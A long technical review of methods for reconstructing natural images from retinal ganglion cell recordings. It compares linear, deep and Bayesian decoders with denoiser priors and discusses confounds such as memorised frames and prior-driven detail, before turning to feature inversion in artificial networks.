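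Regression decoders also allow comparisons between cell types. ON parasol cells alone gave a correlation of 0.64 and OFF parasol cells alone 0.67, against 0.76 for both together. Reconstructions from ON cells were poor in the dark parts of the photographs, and those from OFF cells were poor in the bright parts. The training photographs, and therefore the pixel covariances, were the same each time, so the differences must come from the cells.

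However, such comparisons can miss a lot. When Brackbill and colleagues replaced the recorded spike counts with the output of a simple model of each cell, the average correlation was 0.79 instead of 0.78, so linear reconstruction is barely affected by anything real cells do beyond that model.

### Deep decoders

In *Reconstruction of Natural Visual Scenes from Neural Spikes with Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) replaced the table of weights with a neural network called the spike-image decoder. Its first stage uses 512 hidden units to convert the spike counts of 80 salamander ganglion cells into an intermediate image of 4,096 pixels. The second stage, a convolutional network similar to those that remove noise from pictures, turns this into the final image. The first stage alone has more than two million weights, and the training set for still images contained 270 photographs.

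Zhang and colleagues trained the network in three ways. In two, both the intermediate image and the final image had to resemble the photograph. In the third, only the final image had to, and the intermediate image looked like noise. All three versions scored about equally well on still photographs.

In the third version, a deep decoder, the same weights interpret the spikes and complete the picture, so a researcher can't separate what the cells contributed from what the decoder learned about pictures. With a linear decoder, a researcher can calculate the pixel covariances separately or replace a filter with a receptive field, but a deep decoder allows neither. Making the intermediate image look like a photograph doesn't solve the problem, because the first stage then learns from photographs too. The alternative is to fit a likelihood and a prior as separate models, as *Fixational eye movements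 enhance the precision of visual information* does.

A nonlinear decoder's advantage can come from what it learns about how neurons fire rather than from a prior about images. Botella-Soler, Deny and colleagues (2018), in *Nonlinear decoding of a complex movie from the mammalian retina*, recorded about a hundred cells in a rat retina during films of small discs that moved at random. Their nonlinear decoders clearly beat linear ones, partly because they could use the precise timing of each cell's spikes to distinguish responses to a change in the light from spontaneous firing under constant light.

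Kim, Brackbill and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Decoding of Natural Images From Large-Scale Primate Retinal Ganglion Recordings*, built a decoder whose stages reveal both kinds of gain. They used macaque responses to 10,000 photographs and kept 100 of the photographs for testing. The main recording had 2,094 units, some probably fragments or mixtures of cells. A linear decoder first reconstructs a blurred version of the photograph. A small neural network then estimates each pixel's missing fine detail from the 25 units most informative about that pixel. Finally, a deblurring network sharpens the sum of the blurred image and the estimated detail.

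| Output | Correlation with the photograph |
|---|---|
| Linear decoder, blurred version only | 0.887 |
| Linear decoder, whole photograph | 0.890 |
| Blurred version plus nonlinear fine detail | 0.901 |
| Linear decoder, whole photograph, then deblurring | 0.903 |
| Blurred version plus nonlinear fine detail, then deblurring | 0.912 |

These correlations are not comparable with the 0.76 of Brackbill and colleagues, because Kim and colleagues calculated them differently.

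The deblurring network receives only the decoded image, not the spikes. By the data processing inequality, it can't add information about the stimulus, so its improvements come from what it learned about photographs and the decoder's typical errors. It raises the linear decoder's score from 0.890 to 0.903, a slightly larger gain than processing the spikes nonlinearly provides. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which gain came from the neurons.

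Kim and colleagues have better evidence that the nonlinear stage uses the spikes. On fine detail alone, the nonlinear decoder's correlation was 0.360, compared with 0.282 for a linear decoder. They then swapped individual 10-millisecond spike counts between repeated showings of the same photograph, which destroyed the timing patterns within each cell's response. The nonlinear decoder's error on fine detail rose by 1.9%, while the linear decoder's hardly changed. The advantage over linear decoding also came from OFF midget cells. There was no gain for ON midget cells, although the recording had nearly as many of them. It is hard to see why the gain would be limited to one cell type if the network had merely learned more about photographs.

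Still, a correlation of 0.36 corresponds to only 13% of the variance in the fine detail. Most of that detail is either missing from the final picture or guessed. Kim and colleagues seem to have been aware of the risk of inventing detail. They left out the part of the usual deblurring method that rewards outputs for passing as real photographs, because they didn't expect near-perfect copies from the edge of the retina, where vision is less sharp.

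### Test stimuli close to the training stimuli

A decoder can also score well because it was trained on stimuli almost identical to those it is tested on. Besides photographs, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed a one-minute film of a swimming salamander. They trained on 1,620 of its 1,800 frames, picked at random to "wash out" the film's correlation over time, and tested on the rest. Random selection removes the order of the frames but leaves near-copies of the test frames in the training set. About 99% of test frames have at least one immediate neighbour there, a thirtieth of a second away.

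Identifying one of 1,800 frames takes less than 11 bits. A decoder could therefore use the spikes to find the approximate moment in the film, then output a memorized frame with all its detail. The film reconstructions did contain fine detail that the reconstructions of separate photographs lacked. The test can't rule out that the network relied on memorized frames, though the extra detail doesn't prove that it did.

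The same problem affects *The Brain-Inspired Decoder for Natural Visual Image Reconstruction* (2022), in which Li, Zheng and colleagues also shuffled the frames of an 1,800-frame film. Using only 49 salamander cells, their three decoders reached a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.73 to 0.82. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern, usually within small windows, and equals 1 for identical images.

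Zhang and colleagues ran a better test of memorisation on simulated spikes. They trained the decoder on handwritten digits without any 8s, and it still reconstructed 8s well, though slightly less accurately than a version trained on all ten digits. This shows that the decoder didn't need to memorise 8s, though it may have memorised strokes that 8s share with other digits. Simulated cells are also easier to decode than real ones.

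Miqueles, Palacios and colleagues (2026), in *Attention maps reveal stimulus-dependent retinal population codes*, avoided the problem of neighbouring frames by splitting their mouse recordings into separate blocks of time. Their decoder outputs the brightness of a flash or the position of a moving ball instead of a picture, which leaves much less room for invented detail. When they removed the cells the decoder weighted most heavily, its accuracy fell steadily. The ball stimulus lasted 20 seconds and ran ten times, so even with time blocks, a fair test has to hold back the same stretch of the path from every repetition.

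Repeated stimuli also affect the highest score in *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (Zhang and Nurmikko, 2026), an SSIM of 0.93 for bars that crossed a mouse retina in eight directions. The decoder was tested on repetitions of the sweeps it had trained on, so it only had to identify the sweep and how far along it was. The paper's result for photographs is harder to explain by repetition, and it supports a more general argument about the limits of decoding.

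### Eighteen decoders with nearly the same score

Zhang and Nurmikko compared 18 decoders using responses that other researchers had recorded from 1,836 ganglion cells in a mouse retina during 4,000 flashed images, half natural and half synthetic. Their own decoder was the smallest, with 5.4 million parameters, and the largest had 1.7 billion. They tested the decoders on 200 images held back from training and scored them with a version of SSIM that ignores the black background. The scores all fell in a narrow band, and the eight they list individually run from 0.80 to 0.82.

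They suggest that the information in the neural data, not the decoders' capacity, sets this ceiling. If so, the plateau would be valuable evidence. One decoder's failure reveals little about what a response lacks, but if 18 very different decoders stop at the same point, the missing detail may not be in the spikes. The comparison does make it unlikely that the ceiling arose because their own network was too small.

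However, the decoders are not all independent. Several, including four of the eight with listed scores, refine the output of another decoder in the comparison instead of decoding the neural responses themselves. That decoder scored 0.82, and the ones that refine its output scored 0.80 to 0.82. Because they can't recover anything about the stimulus that it discarded, their scores are weak evidence about what the spikes encode.

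The decoders that start from the responses share a preprocessing step. Zhang and Nurmikko place each cell's firing rate at the centre of its receptive field on a 32 by 32 grid, spread it slightly and add up the overlapping contributions. In each time bin, this turns 1,836 firing rates into 1,024 grid values. At least 812 independent patterns of activity across the cells can therefore be added without changing the grid, so no decoder that reads the grid can detect them. These patterns may be mostly noise, but the comparison can't show that.

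The grid also mixes ON and OFF cells, because the recording with flashed images had no labels for them. In a separate recording with labels, Zhang and Nurmikko found that keeping the types apart improved reconstruction quality more than adding cells did. Spike timing preserves some of the distinction, since the decoders receive 80 time bins that cover both the flash and the darkness after it. But Brackbill and colleagues found that ON and OFF cells carry quite different parts of a photograph, so combining them could easily reduce reconstruction quality.

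All the decoders were also trained on the same few thousand images. A network with 1.7 billion parameters may need far more examples to benefit from its size. "Limited by the neural data" could then mean that there were too few pairs of images and responses, rather than that the responses lacked information. Brackbill and colleagues tested how much their linear decoder depended on the amount of training data, and it typically kept 95% to 98% of its performance with half as much. A large network might depend on the amount much more.

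Work on the visual cortex suggests that giving a decoder the right additional knowledge about the neurons still helps when data are scarce. *MEIcoder* (Sobotka, Baroni and Antolík, 2025) gave its decoder the image that most excites each neuron, and the decoder did especially well on small datasets with few neurons. Several general-purpose decoders could therefore level off at similar performance, well below what a decoder with better knowledge of the cells could extract from the same recordings.

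A correlation computed over the whole image may hide differences between decoders. In Kim and colleagues' work on real retinas, a nonlinear decoder raised the correlation for fine detail from 0.282 to 0.360 compared with linear decoding, but the correlation for the whole photograph rose only from 0.890 to 0.901. Someone who looked only at the whole-photograph correlations might have concluded that linear decoding could not be improved.

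SSIM differs from correlation and can detect large failures. In Zhang and Nurmikko's tests with drifting stripes, it fell from 0.93 when the pattern changed once per second to 0.51 when it changed 15 times per second. It is less clear whether SSIM detects small gains in detail. For the photographs, it compares windows 11 pixels wide, while each square of the input grid spans 16 pixels of the 512-pixel-wide image. None of the decoders has much direct spatial information at that scale, so it isn't surprising that their scores are similar.

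*Learnable Diffusion Framework for Mouse V1 Neural Decoding* reports a related pattern in the visual cortex. Neurons that responded strongly to images with many edges tended to correlate negatively with SSIM, which the paper interprets as a trade-off between fine detail and structural similarity. A simpler explanation is that images with many edges are harder to reconstruct, so the result only weakly supports the idea that SSIM undervalues detail.

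The comparison also lacks a baseline. Zhang and Nurmikko report that always guessing the centre gives an error of 9.10 grid squares for the position of a moving digit, compared with 1.33 for their decoder, so the spikes clearly contribute. They give no such figure for photographs. Scores of 0.80 to 0.82 would be much weaker evidence that the spikes contribute if a decoder that ignored them scored 0.75 than if it scored 0.30.

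Zhang and Nurmikko conclude that better reconstructions will require richer recordings, not larger decoders. They may be right, but their results support only the narrower claim that a larger network doesn't help with this grid, these training images and this score. Even if they have found a real limit on reconstruction quality, it would apply to responses averaged over several showings of each image, not to the spikes from a single showing.

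Evidence that the neurons limit reconstruction is stronger when the score changes with the neurons recorded. Across the 15 macaque recordings, Brackbill and colleagues found better reconstructions from retinas with smaller receptive fields, with a correlation of −0.7 between field size and performance. In the seven recordings with enough parasol and midget cells, adding midget cells to parasol cells raised the average correlation between reconstructions and images from 0.77 to 0.81. Zhang and Nurmikko could run a similar test by removing cells at random and retraining the decoders. If the scores hardly fell with half the cells gone, the number of recorded cells would probably not explain the plateau.

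## Retinal decoders with a separate image prior

*Maximum a posteriori natural scene reconstruction from retinal ganglion cells* (Wu, Brackbill and colleagues, 2022) introduced a decoder for macaque recordings in which the likelihood and the image prior are separate models. Researchers can therefore replace either model without changing the other. Two years later, the same group used the decoder in *Fixational eye movements enhance the precision of visual information* to find out how small eye movements affect the retinal signal.

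### A model of each cell

The encoding model works in steps of one millisecond, so short that a cell fires at most once per step. For each cell and each step, it adds up four things:

- the light in and around the cell's receptive field over the recent past, weighted by a stimulus filter
- the effect of the cell's own recent spikes, given by a spike-history filter
- the effect of its neighbours' recent spikes, given by coupling filters
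- a constant that sets the baseline.

If the sum is *g*, the probability of a spike in that millisecond is e^g/(1 + e^g). For example, a constant of −4.6 by itself gives a probability of 1%, or about ten spikes per second. If the photograph adds 2, the probability rises to 7%, and if a neighbour's spike adds another 0.5, it rises to 11%. But if the cell itself has just fired and the history filter subtracts 3, the probability drops to 0.6%. (These numbers are invented.)

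Wu and colleagues fitted the filters separately for each cell, choosing the values that made the recorded spikes most probable, with a penalty on unnecessary weights. The fitted model has about 1.5 million parameters, compared with about 240 million for the decoder of Kim and colleagues. Once the filters are fixed, the model gives a likelihood for any candidate photograph by multiplying the probabilities of what each cell did in each millisecond. The first of their four recordings with flashed photographs has 691 cells and a window of 150 milliseconds, which requires multiplying more than 100,000 probabilities.

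The model reduces a flashed photograph to one number per cell, the sum of the pixels weighted by that cell's stimulus filter. Each photograph has 40,960 pixels, but the likelihood depends on only 691 weighted sums. Changes to the picture that don't affect these sums make up the model's null space, and only the prior distinguishes between pictures that differ in this way. Real cells may well be sensitive to some of these changes, but the decoder can't use that sensitivity.

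### Why a denoiser contains a prior

Wu and colleagues used a denoiser as the prior. They trained it on ImageNet photographs with added random noise, without using any retinal data. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli explain in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser* (2020) why such a network must contain a prior.

Let *y* be a clean image *x* plus normally distributed noise of variance σ². The guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all the clean images that could have produced *y*, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Nobody can calculate that mean without knowing which images are probable. A result from 1961, which Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli credit to Miyasawa, gives the exact relationship:

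x̂(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p(y)

Here x̂(y) is the denoised image, and p(y) is the probability density of noisy images, which is the prior blurred by the noise. The symbol ∇ gives the direction and steepness of the fastest increase. So a perfect denoiser moves a noisy image towards more probable images, and the size of the correction shows how steeply the log probability rises.

The formula follows from differentiating the density of noisy images, p(y) = ∫ g(y − x) p(x) dx, where g is the bell curve of the noise. Differentiating g with respect to *y* produces a factor of (x − y)/σ². By Bayes' rule, dividing g(y − x) p(x) by p(y) gives the posterior, and the posterior average of x − y is x̂(y) − y. So ∇ log p(y) = (x̂(y) − y)/σ², and multiplying both sides by σ² gives the formula.

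A denoiser can use more information about a set of images than means and covariances, as an example with a single pixel shows. Suppose that in one set the pixel follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that in another it is always −1 or +1, with equal probability. The mean and variance are the same in both sets. With a noise variance of 0.25 and a noisy value of 0.3, the best denoiser for the first set outputs 0.24, while the best denoiser for the second outputs 0.83 because the pixel is never grey in that set. A linear decoder, which uses only means and covariances, would treat the two sets identically.

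A real network only approximates the perfect denoiser, and Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli point out that its prior also depends on its architecture and training. The prior in the retinal experiments was unusually well suited to the test because its training images and the photographs shown to the retina both came from ImageNet.

### Alternating between the spikes and the prior

With *x* for the image and *r* for the spikes, Wu and colleagues look for the image that minimises

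−log p(r | x) − λ log p(x)

The first term is large when the image explains the spikes badly, and the second is large when it doesn't look like a photograph. The number λ sets the weight of the prior. The denoising network never outputs p(x), so they can't minimise this sum directly. They keep two versions of the image instead, *x* and *z*, and alternate between two steps:

1. In the likelihood step, they change *x* to minimise −log p(r | x) + (ρ/2)|x − z|². This makes *x* fit the spikes better without moving it too far from *z*.
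2. In the denoising step, they change *z* to minimise −λ log p(z) + (ρ/2)|z − x|². This is the same problem as finding the most probable clean photograph behind *x*, if *x* contained noise of variance λ/ρ. A single pass through the network gives an approximate answer.

The answer is approximate because the network outputs the mean of the possible clean images, which is not always the most probable image. The mean and the most probable image agree when the noise is small. Over ten rounds ρ increases, so the assumed noise shrinks and the two versions of the image have to converge. The likelihood step has only one minimum, so it can't get stuck in a false solution. In 2022 Wu and colleagues found that starting from random noise instead of a linear reconstruction made no significant difference.

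In the earlier two-pixel example, the cell does not respond to pixel 2, so the spikes affect only pixel 1 in the likelihood step. The denoising step then pulls pixel 2 towards 0.9 times pixel 1. With λ = 1, the procedure estimates pixel 1 as 0.8 times the response and pixel 2 as 0.72 times the response, the same as linear decoding. Doubling λ changes these factors to 0.67 and 0.60, and halving it changes them to 0.89 and 0.80. A smaller λ gives the response more weight, but pixel 2 remains 0.9 times pixel 1 for any λ above zero.

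Bayes' rule sets λ to 1, but Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of λ and ρ on 80 of the test photographs and kept the one with the highest MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares images at several resolutions. Because the prior's weight was chosen to maximize MS-SSIM, the output isn't strictly the most probable image under the two models. Tuning on test photographs also leaks a little information from the test set, though this seems to be harmless. On a further set of photographs in the 2022 paper that played no part in the tuning, the average was 0.688 instead of 0.689 for one retina and 0.673 instead of 0.668 for the other.

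Even the most probable image may not be the true one. Zhang, Cottaris and Brainard used a similar method in simulations of the eye's cones, and they show an example in which the true image had a slightly lower likelihood and a slightly lower prior probability than the reconstruction. They attribute this mainly to noise in the cones and possibly to an imperfect prior.

Many other images may also be nearly as probable. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli draw random samples of plausible images instead of searching for a single best one. When they blanked out a block of 30 by 30 pixels, each random start filled it differently, and each result looked natural. They write that with very few measurements, the algorithm relies on the prior to "hallucinate" what is missing.

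Zhang, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Compressed Sensing for Image Reconstruction with Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, found the same with handwritten digits. All their samples looked like real digits, however few measurements they used, but the samples converged on the original only as the number of measurements grew. A decoder that outputs one image doesn't show how much the samples differ from each other, so posterior sampling can serve as a control.

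In their 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues report that their retinal reconstructions were sharper than those of earlier decoders and often recovered more straight edges, but sometimes contained "hallucinated naturalistic structure not present in the stimulus images". They expected this wherever the spikes were noisy and the prior dominated.

The method of Wu and colleagues had about the same MS-SSIM as the decoder of Kim and colleagues (0.689 against 0.687 in one retina, 0.668 against 0.675 in the other), but a worse peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures squared error in decibels (higher is better). The ratio was 19.5 against 20.2 in the first retina and 18.5 against 19.8 in the second. The larger gap corresponds to roughly a third more squared error. Wu and colleagues reasonably note that their method doesn't aim to minimise squared error, but both scores matter for judging whether a particular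 edge was in the photograph.

### Replacing the prior or the encoding model

In the 2024 paper, Wu and colleagues replaced each of the two models with a simpler one. The simple prior assumes only that coarse patterns of light and dark are stronger than fine ones, in a fixed proportion. It contains no information about how the patterns line up, and therefore none about edges. The simple encoding model has no spike-history or coupling filters and counts spikes in bins of about 8 milliseconds. The table gives the average MS-SSIM for each of the four recordings.

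| Decoder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full encoding model, denoiser prior | 0.685 | 0.652 | 0.660 | 0.652 |
| Full encoding model, simple prior | 0.612 | 0.573 | 0.577 | 0.565 |
| Simple encoding model, denoiser prior | 0.635 | 0.613 | 0.597 | 0.603 |
| Linear decoding | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.578 | 0.575 |
| Decoder of Kim and colleagues | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.651 | 0.653 |

In the first recording, replacing the simple prior with the denoiser raised the score from 0.612 to 0.685. Both reconstructions used the same spikes and the same model of the cells, so the whole gain came from a better model of photographs. It doesn't show that the retina carries any additional information.

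The gain may still be evidence about the retina, because a decoder with a better prior can make better use of the same spikes. If a faint difference in firing fits two pictures, and one of them could not be a real photograph, a good prior lets the decoder choose correctly. The reconstruction then follows the stimulus more closely, which raises the lower bound on the encoded information. But MS-SSIM would also rise if the denoiser gave every picture the crisp edges and smooth surfaces typical of photographs, and the average score can't separate these two effects.

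Most of the advantage over linear decoding appears only when the full encoding model is combined with the denoiser. With the simple prior, the full encoding model did slightly worse than linear decoding in all four recordings, although it describes the cells in far more detail. Linear regression learns its covariances from the training photographs, whereas the simple prior has a fixed form, and the reconstructions made with it looked grainy. With the denoiser and the simple encoding model, the score was only 0.011 above linear decoding in the first recording and 0.003 below it in the second. The comparison doesn't include a decoder with both simple models, which would help to show how far the two gains depend on each other.

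The ranking also depends on the score. For the second retina in the 2022 paper, combining the denoiser with a simple encoding model did better on MS-SSIM than combining the full encoding model with the simple prior (0.601 against 0.584), but worse on squared error (17.0 decibels against 17.3). The prior therefore appears to matter more when reconstructions are scored by MS-SSIM, and the encoding model when they are scored by squared error.

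### Keeping the prior and changing the spikes

It is more informative to keep the prior fixed and change what the neurons provide. If the reconstructions then improve, a better prior can't be the reason. This comparison was the main purpose of the 2024 paper.

Our eyes drift slightly even when we look steadily at one point, which might blur the retinal signal or improve it. To imitate the drift, Wu and colleagues showed each photograph for half a second and shifted it by a small random amount 120 times a second. The decoder had to estimate both the photograph and the movement from the spikes. It alternated between updating its estimate of the photograph and updating a set of ten possible movement paths according to how well they explained the spikes.

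The decoder's average MS-SSIM was 0.677, 0.652 and 0.638 in the three recordings. It scored only slightly higher when given the true path (0.685, 0.656 and 0.646), and clearly lower when it wrongly assumed that the image had stayed still (0.642, 0.617 and 0.615). The spikes therefore contain enough information about the movement to correct for most of it.

Because the movement was random, it was larger in some trials than in others, and the reconstructions got better as it increased, over nearly the whole range tested. The design rules out several other explanations:

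- They drew the movements independently of the photographs, so the trials with more movement shouldn't have had easier pictures.
- The improvement also appeared when the decoder knew the true path, and estimates of the path got worse as the movement grew. Better knowledge of the path therefore can't be the cause.
- LPIPS, a similarity score based on neural networks trained to classify images, gave similar results.

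The encoding model suggests why movement helps. For a still image, each cell contributes one weighted sum of pixels. When the image shifts, the same filter covers slightly different pixels, so the cell contributes a new sum and the reconstruction relies less on the prior for details. Movement also made the cells fire more, by 2% to 3% for every additional 10 micrometres, which Wu and colleagues accept may explain some of the improvement. That part of the improvement would still come from a better retinal signal.

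The absolute position of the reconstructed image was arbitrary, so the researchers shifted it over a range of positions and kept the best score. This gives the decoder some help because the best position is chosen by comparison with the true photograph, but shifting the image cannot add edges to it.

The same approach can test how precise spike timing has to be. Wu and colleagues moved each recorded spike by a random amount, with a standard deviation of between 1 and 40 milliseconds. For flashed photographs, the scores fell gradually up to about 10 milliseconds and then more steeply. For moving photographs, the decline began at about 2 to 5 milliseconds. For every amount of jitter, they refitted the encoding models and chose new values of λ and ρ. Otherwise, the scores might have dropped just because the decoder had been fitted to precise spikes and was given imprecise ones. But the test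 doesn't show which kind of precision matters, because jitter disturbs both the rhythm of each cell and the synchrony between neighbours.

They also reconstructed the moving photographs from one group of cells at a time. In all three recordings, midget cells alone gave better pictures than parasol cells alone, with more fine detail and smaller errors in the estimated eye position. Midget cells sit closer together, so this compares whole populations rather than individual cells.

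All these results apply to peripheral retina, where the drift moves an image across only one or two receptive fields, compared with 15 to 20 at the centre of the retina.

A fixed prior fills in more when the spikes provide less information, so it can hide part of the loss. Suppose the two-pixel example had a second cell, just as noisy as the first, that responded to pixel 2. Removing that cell would raise the error on pixel 2 by 0.2, from 0.15 to 0.35. If the pixels were uncorrelated, removing it would raise the error by 0.8, from 0.2 to 1. A small increase in error can therefore mean either that a cell carries little information or that the prior can replace the information it carries.

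### What the decoder must know about correlated cells

Neighbouring ganglion cells tend to fire together, partly because they respond to the same parts of the image, which produces signal correlations. They can also share random fluctuations unrelated to the image, which produce noise correlations. Wu and colleagues ran two tests of whether such correlations matter, and got quite different results.

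In one test they removed the coupling filters from the encoding model, refitted it and decoded the same spikes. The average MS-SSIM fell by 0.023 to 0.037 for flashed photographs and by 0.010 to 0.039 for moving ones. In the other test they kept the coupled model but shuffled each cell's responses independently across repeated showings of the same photograph. This destroys the noise correlations but keeps each cell's own behaviour and the signal correlations. The average MS-SSIM fell by less than 0.008 in all seven comparisons, and in one the drop was indistinguishable from zero.

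The tests measure different things, and *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* describes two measures that make the distinction precise. The first is the information left in the responses after shuffling, which shows how correlations affect what the population encodes. The second is the information that a decoder can extract from the original responses without modeling the correlations, which shows what a decoder has to know to read the code.

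The two can differ greatly even with only two cells. Suppose both cells respond to brightness, but the second responds half as strongly as the first. Each cell's noise has variance 1, and the correlation between the two cells' noise is 0.8. The table gives the Fisher information about brightness, which for a decoder's estimate is the inverse of its error variance.

| Responses | Decoder | Fisher information |
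|---|---|---|
| First cell only | Best possible | 1.00 |
| Both cells | Best possible | 1.25 |
| Both cells, shuffled | Best possible | 1.25 |
| Both cells | Assumes independent noise | 0.76 |
| Both cells, shuffled | Expects correlated noise | 0.45 |

Shuffling doesn't change the amount of information, but a decoder that ignores the correlation loses more than a third of it and does worse with two cells than with one. The best decoder subtracts half of the second response from the first, which cancels some of the shared noise. The decoder that ignores the correlation treats the noise as independent and adds half of the second response instead, which also adds shared noise.

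Ruda, Zylberberg and Field (2020), in *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes*, recorded small groups of neighbouring cells in rat retinas and decoded the brightness of one square in a flickering checkerboard. In bright light, a model with coupling between cells extracted 22% more information than a model that treated the cells' noise as independent. In light as dim as moonlight, where the noise correlations were stronger, it extracted 105% more. In dim light, the independent model usually did worse with the whole group than with the central cell alone. A group of cells can't carry less information than one of its members, so that loss must come from the decoder.

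Shuffling hardly hurt the macaque decoder, even though the coupled model had learned from unshuffled spikes, so the decoder evidently didn't rely much on noise correlations. In the two-cell example, a decoder that did would have dropped from 1.25 to 0.45. Wu and colleagues instead attributed the benefit of the coupling filters to signal correlations. The coupled model reproduced how often neighbouring cells fired together in both the original and the shuffled data. The uncoupled model often failed to do so in either, even though the shuffled data contain no noise correlations.

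This means the uncoupled model was wrong about how the image drives the cells. Its stimulus filters are linear, but real ganglion cells combine light in more complicated ways. Suppose two neighbours both fire extra spikes in response to a fine texture that a linear filter can't detect. An uncoupled decoder has to attribute the extra spikes to brightness or darkness, and it counts them twice, as though they were independent evidence. A coupled decoder can attribute some of one cell's spikes to its neighbour's, which reduces the error. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't prove it. If it is right, an encoding model with better stimulus filters might not need the coupling.

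So the loss of 0.010 to 0.039 shows that this decoder needs the coupling filters to interpret the spikes well, not that correlated firing carries extra information about the photograph. The small loss from shuffling is better evidence about the code, and it suggests that noise correlations add little information for photographs in daylight. The macaque recordings used light at the low end of the daylight range, so the conclusion may not hold in moonlight.

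### When a wrong encoding model creates a difference

The same problem could affect the other comparisons. Better reconstructions in one condition raise the lower bound on the information encoded there, but they don't necessarily mean that more is encoded than in the other condition, where the decoder may be missing more.

Eye movements improved the reconstructions, but this could happen without any change in the information the retina carries if the encoding model predicted responses to moving images better than responses to nearly still ones. Similarly, the comparison between midget and parasol cells would favor midget cells if linear filters described their responses better. Researchers could check this by measuring how well the model predicts the spikes in each condition. If it predicts them equally well, a difference in reconstruction quality is easier to attribute to the retina. This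 objection applies less to the experiment on spike timing, because Wu and colleagues refitted the model for every amount of jitter.

Zhang, Cottaris and Brainard avoid the problem by simulating the eye. They calculate its response from a detailed model of the screen, the lens and the cones, and then reconstruct the image using the same model as the likelihood. The encoding model is therefore exactly right for the simulated eye, though not necessarily for a living one. Their prior, which is simpler than a denoiser, treats small patches of an image as combinations of learned patterns, most of which contribute little to any one patch.

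The simulated patch of retina is one degree wide and has about 11,000 cones, while each colour image consists of 49,152 numbers. At least 38,000 independent changes to an image therefore fall in the null space.

Simulations of colour blindness show how to separate the contributions of the eye and the prior. Zhang, Cottaris and Brainard removed one type of cone at a time and reconstructed the same photographs from noise-free responses. The shapes survived, but the colours shifted in a different way for each missing type. Without noise, the original photograph always fitted the responses at least as well as the reconstruction did, so the prior was responsible for every difference between the two. But the prior was the same each time, so the differences between the three types of colour blindness must come from which cones were missing.

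A milder form of colour blindness shows that losing information to noise is different from never collecting it. The M cones in this condition respond to almost the same wavelengths as the L cones. In bright light, the small difference between the two types was enough for reconstructions from the simulated eye to have nearly normal colours. In dimmer light, noise obscured that difference, and the reconstructions lost colours that reconstructions from a normal eye kept. Only a decoder built on the exact encoding could show this so clearly, because with real recordings an error in the model of the M cones could also explain the lost colours.

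Even an incorrect reconstruction can be good evidence. When Zhang, Cottaris and Brainard simulated very fine stripes bypassing the eye's optics, the reconstructions showed coarser, irregular patterns. The cones are too far apart to sample such stripes accurately, so they respond much as they would to a coarse pattern. People shown such stripes in experiments have reported seeing zebra stripes at about the same fineness. In peripheral vision, they sometimes see vertical stripes as horizontal, which the simulation also reproduced. The false patterns are therefore unlikely to be just an artifact of the decoder.

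However, even when the encoding model is known, the conclusions can still depend on the prior. In a 2022 poster, *Image Reconstruction from Cone Excitations using the Implicit Prior in a Denoiser*, Zhang, Kadkhodaie and colleagues repeated several of the cone analyses with a denoiser and compared its results for different mixtures of cones with those from the simpler prior. More comparisons of neural populations should be repeated with a second prior.

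In their 2024 paper on handwritten digits, Zhang, Kadkhodaie and colleagues searched for the set of measurements that gives the best reconstructions. For a prior that contains only means and covariances, the best measurements are of the patterns along which the images vary most. With a denoiser as the prior, other measurements worked better, by up to 4.7 decibels for digits. The best measurements also differed between digits and faces, and between optimising for SSIM and optimising for squared error. A different prior or score could therefore reverse a claim that one group of cells supports better reconstructions than another, even if the same decoder was used for both groups.

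## Reconstructing images from the activations of artificial networks

Researchers studying artificial networks don't need to fit an encoding model, because they can compute the activation that any image produces. Feature inversion is the reconstruction of an input from one layer's activation. Researchers can either search for an image that produces the target activation or train a second network to turn activations into images. The two methods can produce very different images from the same activation, largely because their priors differ.

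### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran their search on a close copy of AlexNet, a photo classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. If Φ(x) is the activation that image *x* produces and Φ₀ is the recorded activation, they look for the image that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + a Σ |xᵢ|⁶ + b Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

The first term measures the mismatch between the two activations. The second keeps the pixel values within a normal range. The third adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth images. The last two terms form a weak prior that contains nothing about faces, grass or animals.

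Mahendran and Vedaldi set *b*, the weight on their weak prior, a hundred times higher for the deepest layers than for the earliest. They chose it partly by eye, to get images that were "visually meaningful". For the last layer, the higher weight raised the average mismatch from 5.3% to 8.5%, where 100% is the typical distance between the activations of two different photographs. So the smooth images they show for that layer fit the activation slightly worse than rougher ones would have.

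Some reconstructions of a flamingo from the network's deep layers contain several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. The network responds to all these pictures in nearly the same way.

### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder on pairs of activations and images from ImageNet to minimise the squared difference between its output and the true image. The decoder learned an implicit prior from the photographs, much as the retinal regression decoders did.

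As with a denoiser, the best output under squared error is the average of all the images that fit, weighted by how probable each one is. If *m* is this average, the expected squared error of any output *c* is

E‖x − c‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − c‖²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on *c*, and the second is zero only when *c* equals *m*. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this average the "expected pre-image". It is sharp where the compatible images agree and blurred where they differ.

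Suppose an activation is equally likely to have come from a photograph of a red car or an otherwise identical photograph of a blue car. The ideal decoder outputs a purple car, even if no car in the ensemble is purple. With colour channels that run from 0 to 1, purple always gives a squared error of 0.5 per pixel, while guessing red or blue gives 0 if correct and 2 if wrong, an average of 1.

This averaging makes the blur informative, but a sharp and correct detail may still come from the prior. Dosovitskiy and Brox demonstrated this with three older, hand-designed image descriptions called HOG, SIFT and LBP. HOG, for example, divides an image into small cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction. The researchers converted every photograph to greyscale before computing the descriptions, so the descriptions contained no direct measurement of colour. They then trained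 decoders to output the original colour photographs.

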